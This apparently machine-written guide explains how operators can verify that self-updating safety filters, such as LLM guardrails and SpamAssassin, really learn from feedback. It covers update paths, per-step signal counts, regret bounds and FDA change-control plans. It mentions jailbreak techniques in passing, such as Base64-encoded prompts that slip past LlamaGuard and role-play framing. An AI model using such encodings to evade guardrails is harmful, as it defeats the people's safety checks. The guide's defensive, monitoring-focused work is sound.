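# How to verify that self-adjusting safety defenses learn from production feedback

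## What a self-adjusting defense is and how it can stop learning unnoticed

A self-adjusting safety defense is a software filter that screens requests to a computer system, blocks those it classes as harmful, and is meant to learn from feedback on its past decisions. For example, a spam filter learns when users click the "junk" button. Intrusion detectors in company networks can learn from security analysts' verdicts, and so can guardrails, which screen the inputs and outputs of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants.

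Operators want defenses that adjust themselves because attacks change. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a well-known guardrail, on 100 harmful prompts. The guardrail blocked 72 of them in plain language, but only 12 when the same prompts were encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

Updating the filter is the obvious remedy, but feedback can get lost between a user's report and the filter without raising an error. The filter then stays the same while the people running it believe it is improving. A filter has stalled when it no longer changes even though the feedback warrants a change.

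### A running example and its errors

A hypothetical chat service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 2,000 of them attacks. Its guardrail blocks 1,500 of the attacks and misses 500. It also wrongly blocks 10,000 benign requests. Users, analysts and other detectors send back 400 feedback signals a day, each one a piece of evidence from live use about a guardrail decision.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
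|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,500 (true positives) | 500 (false negatives) | 2,000 |
| Benign requests | 10,000 (false positives) | 988,000 (true negatives) | 998,000 |
| Total | 11,500 | 988,500 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the filter blocks, here 1,500 / 2,000, or 75%. Precision is the share of blocked requests that were attacks, here 1,500 / 11,500, or 13%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 22 on a scale of 0 to 100.

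Accuracy is close to useless when attacks are this rare. The guardrail gets 98.95% of its decisions right, but one that blocked nothing would get 99.8%. F1 can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of attacks and benign requests in the test. On a test of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign requests, the same guardrail would miss 250 attacks and wrongly block about 10 benign requests, for an F1 of 85. Anyone comparing a published F1 with one from live traffic should first check the mix of requests behind each.

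Recall is also not enough by itself. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs in production. In one test on prompts with role-play framing, an early version caught 97% of the attacks but also blocked 67% of the harmless requests.

The chat service's guardrail makes 10,500 mistakes a day. Even if each of the 400 feedback signals identified a different mistake, they would cover fewer than 4% of the mistakes, so the guardrail has little feedback to lose.

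### What feedback can change

Some filters, such as Sangfor's guardrail, use feedback to change their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Once Sangfor's security team confirms that a new kind of attack is getting through, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. The system keeps every example that the current guardrail gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, adds some of the easier ones, and retrains the guardrail. Ming and colleagues report that a round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. On one new threat, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, the guardrail's F1 score rose from 22 to 99.

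Other filters add examples or rules to a store instead of changing the model. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each prompt with a collection of known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. A separate detector reads the model's answers. When it catches an attack that the prompt check missed, the system adds the prompt to the collection. Starting from nothing, the system raised its detection rate from 3% to 80% after about 90 adversarial prompts.

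The smallest change is to a decision threshold, the score at which the filter starts to block. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) describes a personal content filter with a separate threshold for each dimension of offensiveness. When a user flags an item as offensive, the filter averages the old threshold with the item's severity score, giving the new score a weight between 0.1 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.60, a severity of 0.40 and a weight of 0.2, the new threshold is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56, which makes the filter slightly stricter. When the user does not flag an item whose severity exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1, the threshold goes up. If a flag on such an item gets lost and the system treats the missing flag as approval, the filter becomes more permissive, instead of stricter, about the kind of content the user objected to.

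Some filters change in more than one place. In *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security*, Momeni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Google retrain an attack detector on analysts' verdicts, then recompute its threshold, aiming for a set number of tickets a day for the analysts. They publish the threshold together with the model because combining new weights with the old threshold would produce a filter they hadn't calibrated.

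### The update path

The update path is every step between a feedback signal and a changed decision in production. We can trace it by following one of the chat service's 500 missed attacks.

The served version, which is the version of the filter now deciding on live requests, first lets the attack through and records its decision. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guardrail in front of Uber's customer-facing AI agents logs each verdict with the version of the policy behind it. Without that version number, an engineer could not tell later which filter made the mistake. A feedback signal then has to arrive, such as a user pressing "report", an analyst closing a ticket or another detector raising an alarm. Almost no requests produce such a signal.

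A signal still has to be turned into a label of harmful or benign before the update can use it, and the label may not match the signal. Momeni and colleagues warn that an analyst may escalate a ticket for reasons unrelated to the command that triggered the alert, or close it as a false alarm because of some unrelated issue. Uber takes more care with this step by having a stronger model judge the interaction without seeing the guardrail's decision. Independent reviewers then settle the disagreements and check a sample of the agreements.

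The next step is the join, which attaches the label to the original request. An update needs the text that the filter screened, not just a ticket number. Privacy rules make this harder. Uber keeps only a sample of the content, redacts or minimizes it, and deletes it on a schedule. That is sensible policy, but under any such schedule, a label that arrives after the text is deleted can't be joined to it.

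The labelled request then goes through a gate, a check that can reject a feedback signal or a finished update. Uber removes duplicates and caps how much any one source can contribute, so a single actor cannot steer the policy. Many filters also have a trigger, a condition that must hold before an update starts. In the AdaptiveGuard system of Yang and colleagues, an update starts only when an input looks unlike the training data. Ming and colleagues found that the system never adapted to two new threats.

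If the trigger fires, the update rule turns the labelled requests into new weights, new entries or a new threshold. A second check usually follows. Sangfor's system releases a retrained guardrail only if F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system discards the attempt and generates fresh data. In all other failing cases, it runs a corrective round of training. After two failures, the case goes to a human. Between April and June 2026, the system released retrained guardrails for 14 of 15 new threats. Retraining failed twice for the other, an attack in a language with little training data.

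Release is a separate step, which engineers often split into several stages. At Uber, a person reviews each candidate policy. The candidate then runs in shadow, evaluating sampled live traffic without affecting users, before it enforces decisions on a limited scale. If it fails at any stage, the old policy stays in force. This is the right design for safety, but from outside, a rejected update looks the same as no update. An update can also go to the wrong place, as when a spam filter trains one database but uses another to classify mail.

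The feedback loop is complete only when a request like the missed attack comes in again and the filter blocks it. Few organizations can trace a signal that far. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on the teams that monitor company networks, found this loop only partly in use and missing a formal, auditable interface that carries analysts' outcomes back into the detectors' settings.

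### Four claims that need separate evidence

"The filter is learning" can mean that feedback arrived, that the filter's state changed, that its decisions changed, or that its decisions improved. People confuse these claims without noticing, and can easily mistake a chart showing that feedback arrived for proof that decisions improved.

Counting shows whether feedback arrived, but not whether any update used it. If 400 signals came in today and 400 labelled requests are in storage, the feedback arrived, but it's possible that no update has ever read those requests.

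An engineer can easily show that a defense has changed by comparing its weights, stored entries or threshold before and after, but a change doesn't prove that it learned anything useful. Retraining on exactly yesterday's data will often give slightly different weights, and a rule store can grow every day to no effect if each new rule matches only requests that older rules already block. A low attack success rate doesn't prove learning either. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) describes a defense in which a language model writes a new blocking rule after each breach, about 240 rules per trial, and reports that only 0.27% of attacks succeeded. But GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, also checks every answer to a prompt that the rules let through, and it did so from the first prompt, when the store was empty. The success rate would probably have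 been much the same if the rule-writing had broken down. The rules' contribution is clearer from a test on held-back attacks, where they intercepted 68.5% before the model could answer.

A side-by-side run shows whether decisions changed by sending the same requests through the old and new versions and counting the verdicts that differ. Uber's shadow stage does this. Pal and colleagues treat the disagreements as cases to investigate, not as error rates, since either policy may be wrong.

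Showing that an update improved a defense requires labels that the update did not train on. Suppose the chat service's guardrail uses feedback to update its state, and its decisions change as a result. It now catches 100 more attacks a day but also wrongly blocks 3,000 more benign requests. Recall rises from 75% to 80%, precision drops from 13% to 11%, and F1 falls from 22% to 19%. Some operators would accept that trade, and others would roll the update back.

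Momeni and colleagues have the stronger kind of evidence. They ran two versions of a detector on a year of distinct command lines from Google's logs, looking for reverse shells, which are commands that give an attacker control of a machine. One version was never retrained after its initial training. The other was retrained daily on analysts' verdicts, starting 180 days before the comparison. The fixed version found 43 real attacks and raised 107 false alarms. The retrained version found the same 43 attacks and 10 more, with 30 false alarms, which raised precision from 29% to 64%. The comparison covers only one type of attack, and recall is unknown because reverse shells that both versions missed aren't counted. Still, both versions ran on the same command lines, and the retrained one missed fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

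### Why no alarm goes off

Operators of a live service usually monitor error rates, response times, and uptime. These measures track how the service handles requests, but a separate process updates the defense. When that process breaks, every request still gets an answer, so the measures can look normal.

Most charts would look the same whether a guardrail is learning or has stalled. Suppose a software change at midnight alters the format of the chat service's request numbers, so labels can no longer be matched to their requests. The service handles its million requests as fast as before. Even if engineers counted each lost label as an error, the 400 errors would be only 0.04% of requests, too few to trigger an alert set at 0.1%. The guardrail blocks 1.15% of requests, and an update that caught another 100 attacks a day, with no new false positives, would raise that only to 1.16%.

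*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, notes that a machine-learning system can stay available and return valid responses while its safety gets worse. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers that the web page *ml phase1 monitoring* repeats in part, includes the rule "Watch for silent failures". In its example, a data table in Google's app store, Play, went six months without an update, and refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2%.

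*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines this condition. A measurement has evaluation blindness toward a class of failure if its readings during such a failure look just like its normal readings and nothing else the operators measure reveals the failure. The blindness is structural if nothing computed from the available signals could reveal the failure, and incidental if a suitable measurement is possible but nobody has installed it. The chat service's broken join is incidental, because a daily count of matched labels would have fallen from 400 to zero. An attack that no user, analyst or detector ever reports is closer to structural blindness.

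Bajaj also classified 19 of 36 public incidents with verifiable sources (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. This figure rests on one author's classification; a second annotator reviewed 20 incidents but checked only the class of failure, not whether it was silent. Five of the 19 were failures of the evaluation system itself, a class that Bajaj defines as silent. Without that class, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The sample leans toward cases severe enough to reach courts and regulators, and it includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software. The study is not about filters, so it does not measure how often their updates stall.

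There is also little evidence on which monitors would catch a silent failure. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Nine of them report an evaluation in live production, and 45 report no formal evaluation.

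## Deciding in advance what counts as learning

The claim that a filter learns from feedback is testable only if the operator writes down beforehand which errors the feedback should correct, how much feedback should be enough, how long the update may take, and how much it may worsen the filter's other decisions. Without these criteria, the claim is almost impossible to disprove. If the weights change, the operator can call that learning, and if they stay the same, the operator can say there was nothing left to correct.

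### A learning claim for the chat service

Suppose that 250 of the chat service's 2,000 daily attacks are harmful prompts encoded in Base64. The guardrail blocks 50 of them and misses 200. Against the other 1,750 attacks, which are of older kinds, its recall is 83%. The operator could write this claim:

> Within 72 hours of receiving its 50th correctly labelled Base64 attack, the served version will block at least 160 of 200 Base64 test attacks that no update has trained on. On a fixed set of 1,000 older attacks, it will miss at most 10 more than today's version. When both versions are run on the same day's traffic, it will block at most 500 more benign requests than today's version. If any of these conditions fails, the claim is false. If 50 such labels do not arrive within 14 days, the feedback supply has failed.

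If the service's 400 daily feedback signals were spread evenly over the guardrail's mistakes, collecting 50 Base64 labels would take about a week. The 200 missed Base64 attacks are only 2% of the 10,500 daily mistakes, so fewer than eight signals a day would concern them. The claim needs the 14-day limit because, without it, a broken "report" button would keep the 72 hours from ever starting, and the claim could never fail.

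The number 50 is a guess that an operator should replace with a figure from experience. Chang and colleagues describe a jailbreak collection that needed about 90 prompts to become effective. A filter that retrains its weights may need more or fewer.

The operator can make the 200 test attacks straight away by encoding harmful prompts that the guardrail already blocks in plain language. A much smaller test would be too easy to pass by luck. With 20 test attacks and a pass mark of 16, a guardrail that blocks only 70% of Base64 attacks would pass about 24% of the time. With 200 attacks and a pass mark of 160, it would pass about 0.1% of the time.

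The limit on false positives keeps an update from passing the test by blocking too much. Suppose developers send the service 5,000 harmless requests a day that contain Base64, such as encoded images. An update that blocked everything in Base64 would stop all 200 test attacks, but it would exceed the limit tenfold. To measure the increase in false positives, reviewers can run the two versions side by side and check only the requests on which they disagree.

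The operator can check that an update that barely meets the limits would still be worth having. With such an update, the guardrail would block 150 more Base64 attacks a day, about 17 fewer older attacks, and 500 more benign requests. Recall would rise from 75% to 82%, and precision from 13.0% to 13.5%. The update in the earlier example, which added 3,000 false positives, would fail, and the operator wouldn't have to argue about it afterwards.

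Passing the test doesn't prove that feedback caused the improvement, since an engineer might have added a rule against Base64 by hand that week. The operator should postpone other changes to the filter until the test is over, or at least record them.

### Regret against the best fixed filter

Researchers in online learning, the theory of programs that make a series of decisions and adjust as they go, have a more general standard. Kakade's *Online Convex Programming and Gradient Descent* describes a setting in which the learner chooses its settings in each round, then finds out how much loss each possible setting would have caused. The losses need not follow any statistical pattern, which makes the theory attractive for security because attackers do not pick their prompts at random.

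The standard measure is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single setting in hindsight:

R_T = Σ loss_t(w_t) − min_u Σ loss_t(u)

Here T is the number of rounds, w_t is the filter's setting in round t, and both sums run over all T rounds. The minimum is the lowest total loss from keeping one setting u throughout, though nobody could have known the best u in advance.

Martin Zinkevich proved in 2003 that a simple update rule, online gradient descent, keeps regret low. After each round, the rule moves the weights a short step in the direction that would have lowered that round's loss fastest. If the step takes them outside the permitted range, the rule uses the nearest permitted point instead. The personal content filter took such a step when it moved its threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 after a flag. The loss was half the squared gap between the threshold and the item's severity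 of 0.40, and the step size was 0.2.

Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2004), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, summarize Zinkevich's result: after T rounds, regret is at most proportional to the square root of T. One version of the bound is

R_T ≤ D × G × √T

where D is the greatest distance between two permitted settings and G is the steepest slope the loss can have. The proof follows the squared distance between the filter's weights and the best fixed setting u. Call the step size η. If the filter's loss in some round exceeds that of u by r, the step reduces the squared distance by at least 2ηr − η²G². The squared distance starts no higher than D² and can't fall below zero, so over T rounds 2ηR_T − Tη²G² ≤ D². Rearranged, this is R_T ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, and the step size D/(G√T) gives the bound.

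For the chat service, suppose D = 10, G = 1, and all 400 daily signals become labelled requests, each counting as one round.

| Labelled requests | Days | Largest possible regret | Average per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 200 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 40,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| 160,000 | 400 | 4,000 | 0.025 |

Quadrupling the number of rounds, T, only doubles the upper bound on total regret, so the bound on average regret per round, DG/√T, halves. As T grows, this bound shrinks toward zero, so in the long run the filter does about as well per request as the best fixed filter, or better.

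Only labelled requests count as rounds, not the service's other 999,600 daily requests. If the update path silently dropped nine labels out of ten, reaching an average of 0.05 would take 1,000 days instead of 100. If it dropped all of them, the bound wouldn't apply, because it assumes that the update rule receives the loss after every decision. Late labels also weaken the bound.

The proof also requires the permitted settings to form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The loss must be convex too, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum of a convex loss that is worse than the global one, because there are none. The squared gap in the threshold example is convex, but a plain count of wrong decisions isn't, because it jumps when the threshold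 crosses a request's score. The losses of deep neural networks aren't convex in the network's weights either, so the bound is only an analogy for a guardrail that retrains a language model.

### When the attackers change

Even when the bound holds, it can guarantee little, because the best fixed filter may itself perform poorly. Suppose all 2,000 daily attacks use Base64 for 50 days, then role-play for the next 50. To keep false positives within its limit, the guardrail can be strict about only one of the two at a time. Assume a strict setting stops every attack of the kind it targets, and the other kind always gets through. Any fixed setting then misses at least 100,000 of the 200,000 attacks.

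A guardrail that is strict about Base64 on the first day and never changes again has a regret of zero, since no fixed filter does better. One that switches a day late misses only 2,000 attacks, which gives it a regret of −98,000. An operator who asked only for low regret would have to accept both, even though the first guardrail has learned nothing.

A stricter measure lets the comparison move. Instead of a single u, it uses a sequence u_1, u_2, and so on up to u_T:

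Σ loss_t(w_t) − Σ loss_t(u_t)

In the example, a comparison that switches on the right day misses no attacks. The unchanging guardrail has a regret of 100,000 against this comparison, while the guardrail that switches a day late has a regret of 2,000, so the measure now distinguishes the guardrail that learned from the one that didn't.

No update rule can do well against every moving comparison, because the comparison may jump somewhere new each round. The bound therefore depends on P, the total distance the comparison moves. Zinkevich's 2003 paper also covers this case. We only need to add to the argument about squared distances that when the comparison moves a distance d, the squared distance to it grows by at most 2Dd. With the best step size, regret is at most G × √(T × (D² + 2DP)).

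In the earlier example of 40,000 labelled requests, with D = 10 and G = 1, the average regret is at most 0.05 if the comparison stays still. The limit rises to 0.09 if the comparison crosses the whole permitted range once, and to 0.23 if it crosses ten times. If it crosses once a day for 100 days, the limit is 0.71, which is a poor guarantee. The average regret still tends to zero if P grows more slowly than T, but it may not if attackers keep moving the comparison at a steady rate.

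The best step size also rises, from 0.05 for a comparison that stays still to 0.71 for one that crosses daily, so a filter needs steps about 14 times as large to keep up with fast attackers. The operator has to choose the step size without knowing how far the attackers will move.

### What it means for the loop to converge

A filter can make bad decisions even after its weights settle, which is when engineers often say that a feedback loop has converged. Suppose a filter has a single weight that starts at 0 and should reach 5, and each update step is half the size of the last, starting with 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The steps always add up to less than 2, so the weight settles without ever reaching 2, whatever the feedback. The guardrail that never left its Base64 setting also had settled weights, and it missed every attack for 50 days.

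A defense can make good decisions while its weights are still changing. If a threshold moves back and forth between 0.55 and 0.60 but no request scores between those values, every decision stays the same. Doubling both the weight and the threshold also leaves decisions unchanged, since a filter that blocks when 2x is greater than 1 blocks the same requests as one that blocks when 4x is greater than 2. And when attackers change their methods, the weights have to change for the decisions to stay good.

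It makes more sense for an operator to define convergence by errors. After a new kind of attack appears, the filter's errors on it must fall to a stated level, within a stated time and amount of feedback, and stay there until the attacks change again. The filter then has to do the same for the next kind. The learning claim for Base64 describes one such recovery, but an operator would have to repeat the tests to see whether the improvement lasts.

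Whether a recovery is fast enough depends on how often attackers change methods. In the running example, 50 labels take about seven days to arrive and the update may take three more. Suppose a new kind of attack lasts 30 days, with 250 attempts a day. A filter that never learned would miss 200 a day, or 6,000 in all. One that just met the claim would miss 200 a day for ten days and 50 a day for the next 20, or 3,000 in all. But if attackers switched to a new kind every ten days, each update would arrive just as they switched. The filter would miss 6,000 attacks in 30 days, as many as if it had never learned, even though every update met its deadline.

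### How regulators ask for change criteria

Medical regulators already ask companies to set criteria before a product changes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale, and a significant change normally needs a new review. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA has authorized such plans through all three of its main review routes.

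FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. In an FDA webinar, Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025) explained that the description covers what the manufacturer intends the algorithm to become as it learns, and the protocol covers how the algorithm will do so while remaining safe. The guidance is nonbinding, but Brown and Szewczyk (2025), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that it also sets out when a change still requires a new submission.

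FDA's December 2024 edition, which the current one replaced, recommends that manufacturers state how often they expect to make updates and any triggers for retraining, keep test data away from developers, and set the acceptance criteria in advance. If a change fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change.

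One of its hypothetical examples resembles a safety filter. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms. The plan requires false alarms to fall significantly and sensitivity (the medical term for recall) to stay within a set margin of the original device's. The retrained software meets both conditions, so the manufacturer can release it. In another scenario, retraining also lets the software predict instability before it begins. The plan had no test for predictions, so the manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise that ability.

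Regulators elsewhere may follow. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) finalized *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). It lists principles for regulators who want to write their own rules, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### Applying change plans to a filter that updates daily

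A chat service's guardrail isn't a medical device, so its operator can choose which FDA recommendations to adopt. The most useful may be to test each new version against both the last version and the original. If the only test were that recall on older attacks must not fall by more than one point from the day before, a guardrail could lose 30 points in a month without failing once. Comparing each version with the original as well would stop the decline on the second or third day.

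Other parts are harder to transfer. FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes. An operator who can't list next month's attacks can still list the permitted kinds of update, such as retraining on new labels or moving the threshold between 0.5 and 0.7. FDA similarly suggests setting clear boundaries on the range of automatic updates. The guidance allows for devices that adapt continuously, but FDA says automatic updates add complexity and advises manufacturers to discuss them with the agency first.

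Daily updates also make a test less reliable. If every update is useless but has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 18 will pass in a year. Reusing the same test attacks every day adds to the problem, because the filter gradually comes to fit those attacks. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this kind of bias. Fresh attacks from live traffic would help, but the chat service gets fewer than eight labelled Base64 attacks a day, so it would need almost a month to collect 200. A practical compromise is to check every daily update against a fixed test set and run the full test on fresh attacks once a month.

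The biggest gap is that a change plan permits updates but doesn't require them. FDA doesn't count it as a deviation if a manufacturer chooses not to make a planned change, so a device that never updates can comply fully. The closest thing to an update requirement is that a device may count as misbranded if its labeling describes a change the manufacturer hasn't made. Leaving a medical device unchanged is usually safe if it worked well when FDA authorized it, but a guardrail gets less effective as attackers find ways around it. Its operator therefore needs to add a deadline, like the 72 hours in the chat service's claim.

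FDA has not yet decided how to handle devices built on generative AI, the kind of technology that language-model guardrails screen. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it asked for views on how to evaluate such devices before they go on sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

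## Counting feedback at every step from report to update

When a filter fails to learn by the deadline in its learning claim, the operator knows that something went wrong but not where. Counting feedback signals at each step of the update path narrows the search to one step. The check is easy to run because it needs no test attacks or second copy of the filter.

### Giving every signal an identifier

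Each feedback signal needs its own identifier from the moment a user, analyst or detector creates it. The request number isn't enough, because a user and an analyst may both report the same request. Each step then logs which signals it received and what happened to them. At every step, this should hold:

entered = passed on + rejected for a recorded reason + still waiting

Any signals left over are unexplained, and there should be none. The operator should group signals by the day they were created, so that Friday's reports aren't compared with labels for Monday's. A signal still waiting after a set time limit should also count as unexplained.

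Here are the chat service's 400 signals from one day:

| Step | Entered | Passed on | Rejected, reason recorded | Still waiting | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store the signal | 400 | 384 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Label it | 384 | 300 | 60 | 24 | 0 |
| Join the label to its request | 300 | 210 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Admit it at the gate | 210 | 42 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Use it in an update | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
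| Put the update into service | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42 |

The service rejected 258 signals for recorded reasons, is still holding 24, and can't account for 118. None of these 400 signals has affected a live decision. An engineer who looked only at the update log would miss them, because it shows 42 examples going in and 42 used.

Matching totals can hide errors that cancel out. If the join drops ten labels and writes ten others twice, it still outputs 210, so the operator should compare the lists of identifiers as well as their lengths. The operator should also count signals, not training examples. Sangfor's system writes about 4,000 examples for each new threat, and that number doesn't show how many reports it used. Each batch of examples should include the identifiers of the signals used to produce it.

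A signal can also disappear before the first count. To catch this, each source can number its signals in sequence. If the store receives numbers 1 to 57 and 60 to 80 from the chat app, two signals are missing. Losing the last signals of the day wouldn't leave a gap in the numbers, so the source should also send its daily total.

### What each ratio reveals

The shares passed on at the six steps are 96%, 78%, 70%, 20%, 100% and 0%.

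At the storage step, the 16 missing signals could be due to network timeouts, which would affect all sources about equally. If they all came from one version of the app, a formatting error would be more likely. At the labelling step, reviewers couldn't decide on 60 signals and hadn't reached 24. A backlog of 24 is harmless for a day, but if it grows by 24 every day, 720 signals will be waiting after a month.

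The overall join ratio of 70% can hide a serious problem that appears only when the ratio is split by source. Suppose 240 of the 300 labels came from users and detectors, and 60 came from analysts. Of the 240, 210 joined and 30 arrived after the service had deleted the text. None of the analysts' labels joined, because the ticket system writes request numbers in a different format. The update path is therefore losing every verdict from the people who probably make the fewest mistakes.

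All 168 rejections at the gate have a recorded reason, so they were deliberate. The counts can't show whether the rejections were correct, and a language-model guardrail's gate may be much too strict. The last ratio, 0%, means an update finished but never reached the served version. If the update were waiting for approval, the 42 signals should have been counted as waiting.

Unexplained losses should be zero every day, but the ratios naturally vary. If each of 300 labels has a 70% chance of joining, the standard deviation of the number joined is √(300 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 8. On roughly 19 days out of 20, between 194 and 226 labels would join. A count of 200 is therefore normal, but 150 is cause for alarm. Real signals often arrive in bunches, which widens the range, so it's better to set alert limits from the service's own history.

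Losses compound from step to step, so only 42 of 400 signals (10.5%) reach an update. Fewer than eight signals a day concern missed Base64 attacks, and only five to six a day remain after labelling. The 50 labels that start the 72-hour clock therefore take about nine days to collect. By then, only about seven of them will have reached the update, so the filter will probably fail the test of the Base64 learning claim, and that would be the correct result.

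If the operator instead counted the 50 labels at the update step, collecting them would take about two months. The 14-day limit would pass first, and the operator would conclude that users were reporting too little, when most of the losses were inside the update path. The operator should therefore count the labels right after labelling.

### SpamAssassin's conditions for learning

SpamAssassin, a free spam filter that many mail servers run, is a good example because its code and years of user complaints are public. The Apache SpamAssassin project released version 4.0.2 in August 2025. The filter adds up each message's points from many rules and marks the message as spam if the total is high enough. Some rules, such as BAYES_99, use a database of words and other fragments from earlier spam and legitimate mail ("ham"). Administrators train this database with `sa-learn`, and the filter can also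 add messages by itself, which is called autolearning.

By default, the filter ignores the database until it holds at least 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, so training on 5,000 spam messages and 199 legitimate ones has no effect on any decision. Apache SpamAssassin's *Bayes doesn't seem to be working for me!* describes the default as conservative and adds that 10 of each can work if someone corrects the early mistakes.

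People still overlook this minimum. Godec (2025), in *No more BAYES hits after upgrades*, reported that a new mail server never applied the learned rules, even after a few days of training. Obradovic (2025) replied in the same thread with the documentation on the 200-message minimum. A count of learned messages would have risen every day while the number of messages scored with the learned rules stayed at zero.

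Autolearning has stricter criteria. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail::SpamAssassin::Plugin::AutoLearnThreshold*, the filter learns a message as legitimate if it scores below 0.1, and as spam only if it scores at least 12, with at least 3 points from the header and at least 3 from the body. The filter therefore does not learn from a message with 12 points from the body and 2 from the header, even though its total is 14.

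The total in the message header can be misleading too, because the autolearning score leaves out the learned rules. If a message shows 15 points and 3.7 of them come from learned rules, autolearning counts only about 11.3, too few to learn the message as spam. The exact figure may differ, since autolearning can use another set of rule scores.

The 3-point requirements are deliberate. In Apache SpamAssassin's *Cannot change required_body_points and required_head_points*, a user wanted to lower both to 2 and was told that this would almost certainly ruin the database. But the reason for an individual rejection is hard to find, because Apache SpamAssassin's *AutoLearnThreshold.pm*, the source code of this gate, writes it only to the debugging output, which administrators have to turn on. The ordinary message header just has "autolearn=no".

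That header can show six states, which Apache SpamAssassin's *Why isn't autolearning working for me?* explains:

| State | Meaning | Place in the count |
|---|---|---|
| ham | Learned as legitimate | Passed on |
| spam | Learned as spam | Passed on |
| no | Did not meet the thresholds or other requirements | Rejected, but the exact reason is only in the debugging output |
| disabled | The settings turn learning off | Rejected by configuration |
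| failed | Learning started but could not finish, for example because the database was locked | Dropped |
| unavailable | Any other reason, possibly that the filter had already learned the message | Unexplained until someone checks |

Versions before 3.0 had only the first three states, so an administrator couldn't tell a deliberate rejection from a locked database. Now they can tell by counting the states over a day's mail. If 50 of 10,000 messages are marked "failed", the database needs attention even though all 10,000 were scanned normally.

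After training by hand, `sa-learn` prints how many messages it learned and how many it examined. The first number can be lower because the program skips messages it has already learned under the same label. The code in Apache SpamAssassin's *sa-learn.raw* also skips messages above a default limit of 500 KB before it counts them, so they appear in neither number. If a folder holds 20 messages and the program examines 18 and learns 12, two were probably too large and six were probably duplicates. The administrator needs the number of files in the folder to notice the two that were never counted.

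The command `sa-learn --sync --spam folder` learns nothing from the folder of spam it is given. Training writes can go to a temporary journal, which `--sync` merges into the database, so an administrator might reasonably expect the command to learn the spam and then merge the result. The program instead merges whatever was already in the journal and exits before reading the folder. Its exit status is 0, the conventional code for success, so a nightly script would carry on as if the training had worked.

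The older name for the option, `--rebuild`, has the same effect. It prints a warning, but only that the name is out of date and `--sync` should replace it. The `--force-expire` option, which removes old entries, also stops the program before it learns. Running the training command first, then `--sync` separately, avoids this. A script can also check for the line with the number of learned messages, which the program never prints when it only merges the journal.

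File permissions can cause a similar failure. In *SpamAssassin and bayesian filtering*, Cramer warned other administrators that the learned part of the filter "will just silently not do anything" if the mail-scanning account can't open the database directory.

### Eighteen messages in the wrong database

In August 2016, Nikolaos Milas, who ran a mail server, asked a mailing list how to make SpamAssassin catch more spam. His server used Amavis, which passes incoming mail to SpamAssassin for scanning. Users sent in spam that had got through, and Milas put it in a folder and ran `sa-learn` on it. The command printed that it had examined 18 messages and learned from all 18.

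Pujol (2016), in *Increasing spam filtering with spamassassin*, noticed that Milas seemed to be running the command as root, the administrator's account, while Amavis ran under its own account. Each account had its own database, so the training probably went into root's database while the scanner read another. The scanner's log supported this diagnosis, since it showed 3,440 spam and 717,405 legitimate messages in the scanner's database, even though Milas had trained only on spam.

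Pujol suspected that a feedback loop in autolearning had produced the huge second number. Some spam scores low enough for the filter to learn it as legitimate. Similar spam then scores even lower, so the filter learns that as legitimate too.

Milas (2016) replied later the same day that the list members' remarks were correct, but nobody in the exchange traced the 18 messages or checked what the 717,405 really were. The lopsided counts could have a simpler cause, since the filter learns a message as legitimate at any score below 0.1 but requires 12 points, from both header and body, to learn one as spam. Testing for a loop would require reading a sample of the messages marked "autolearn=ham" and counting the spam among them.

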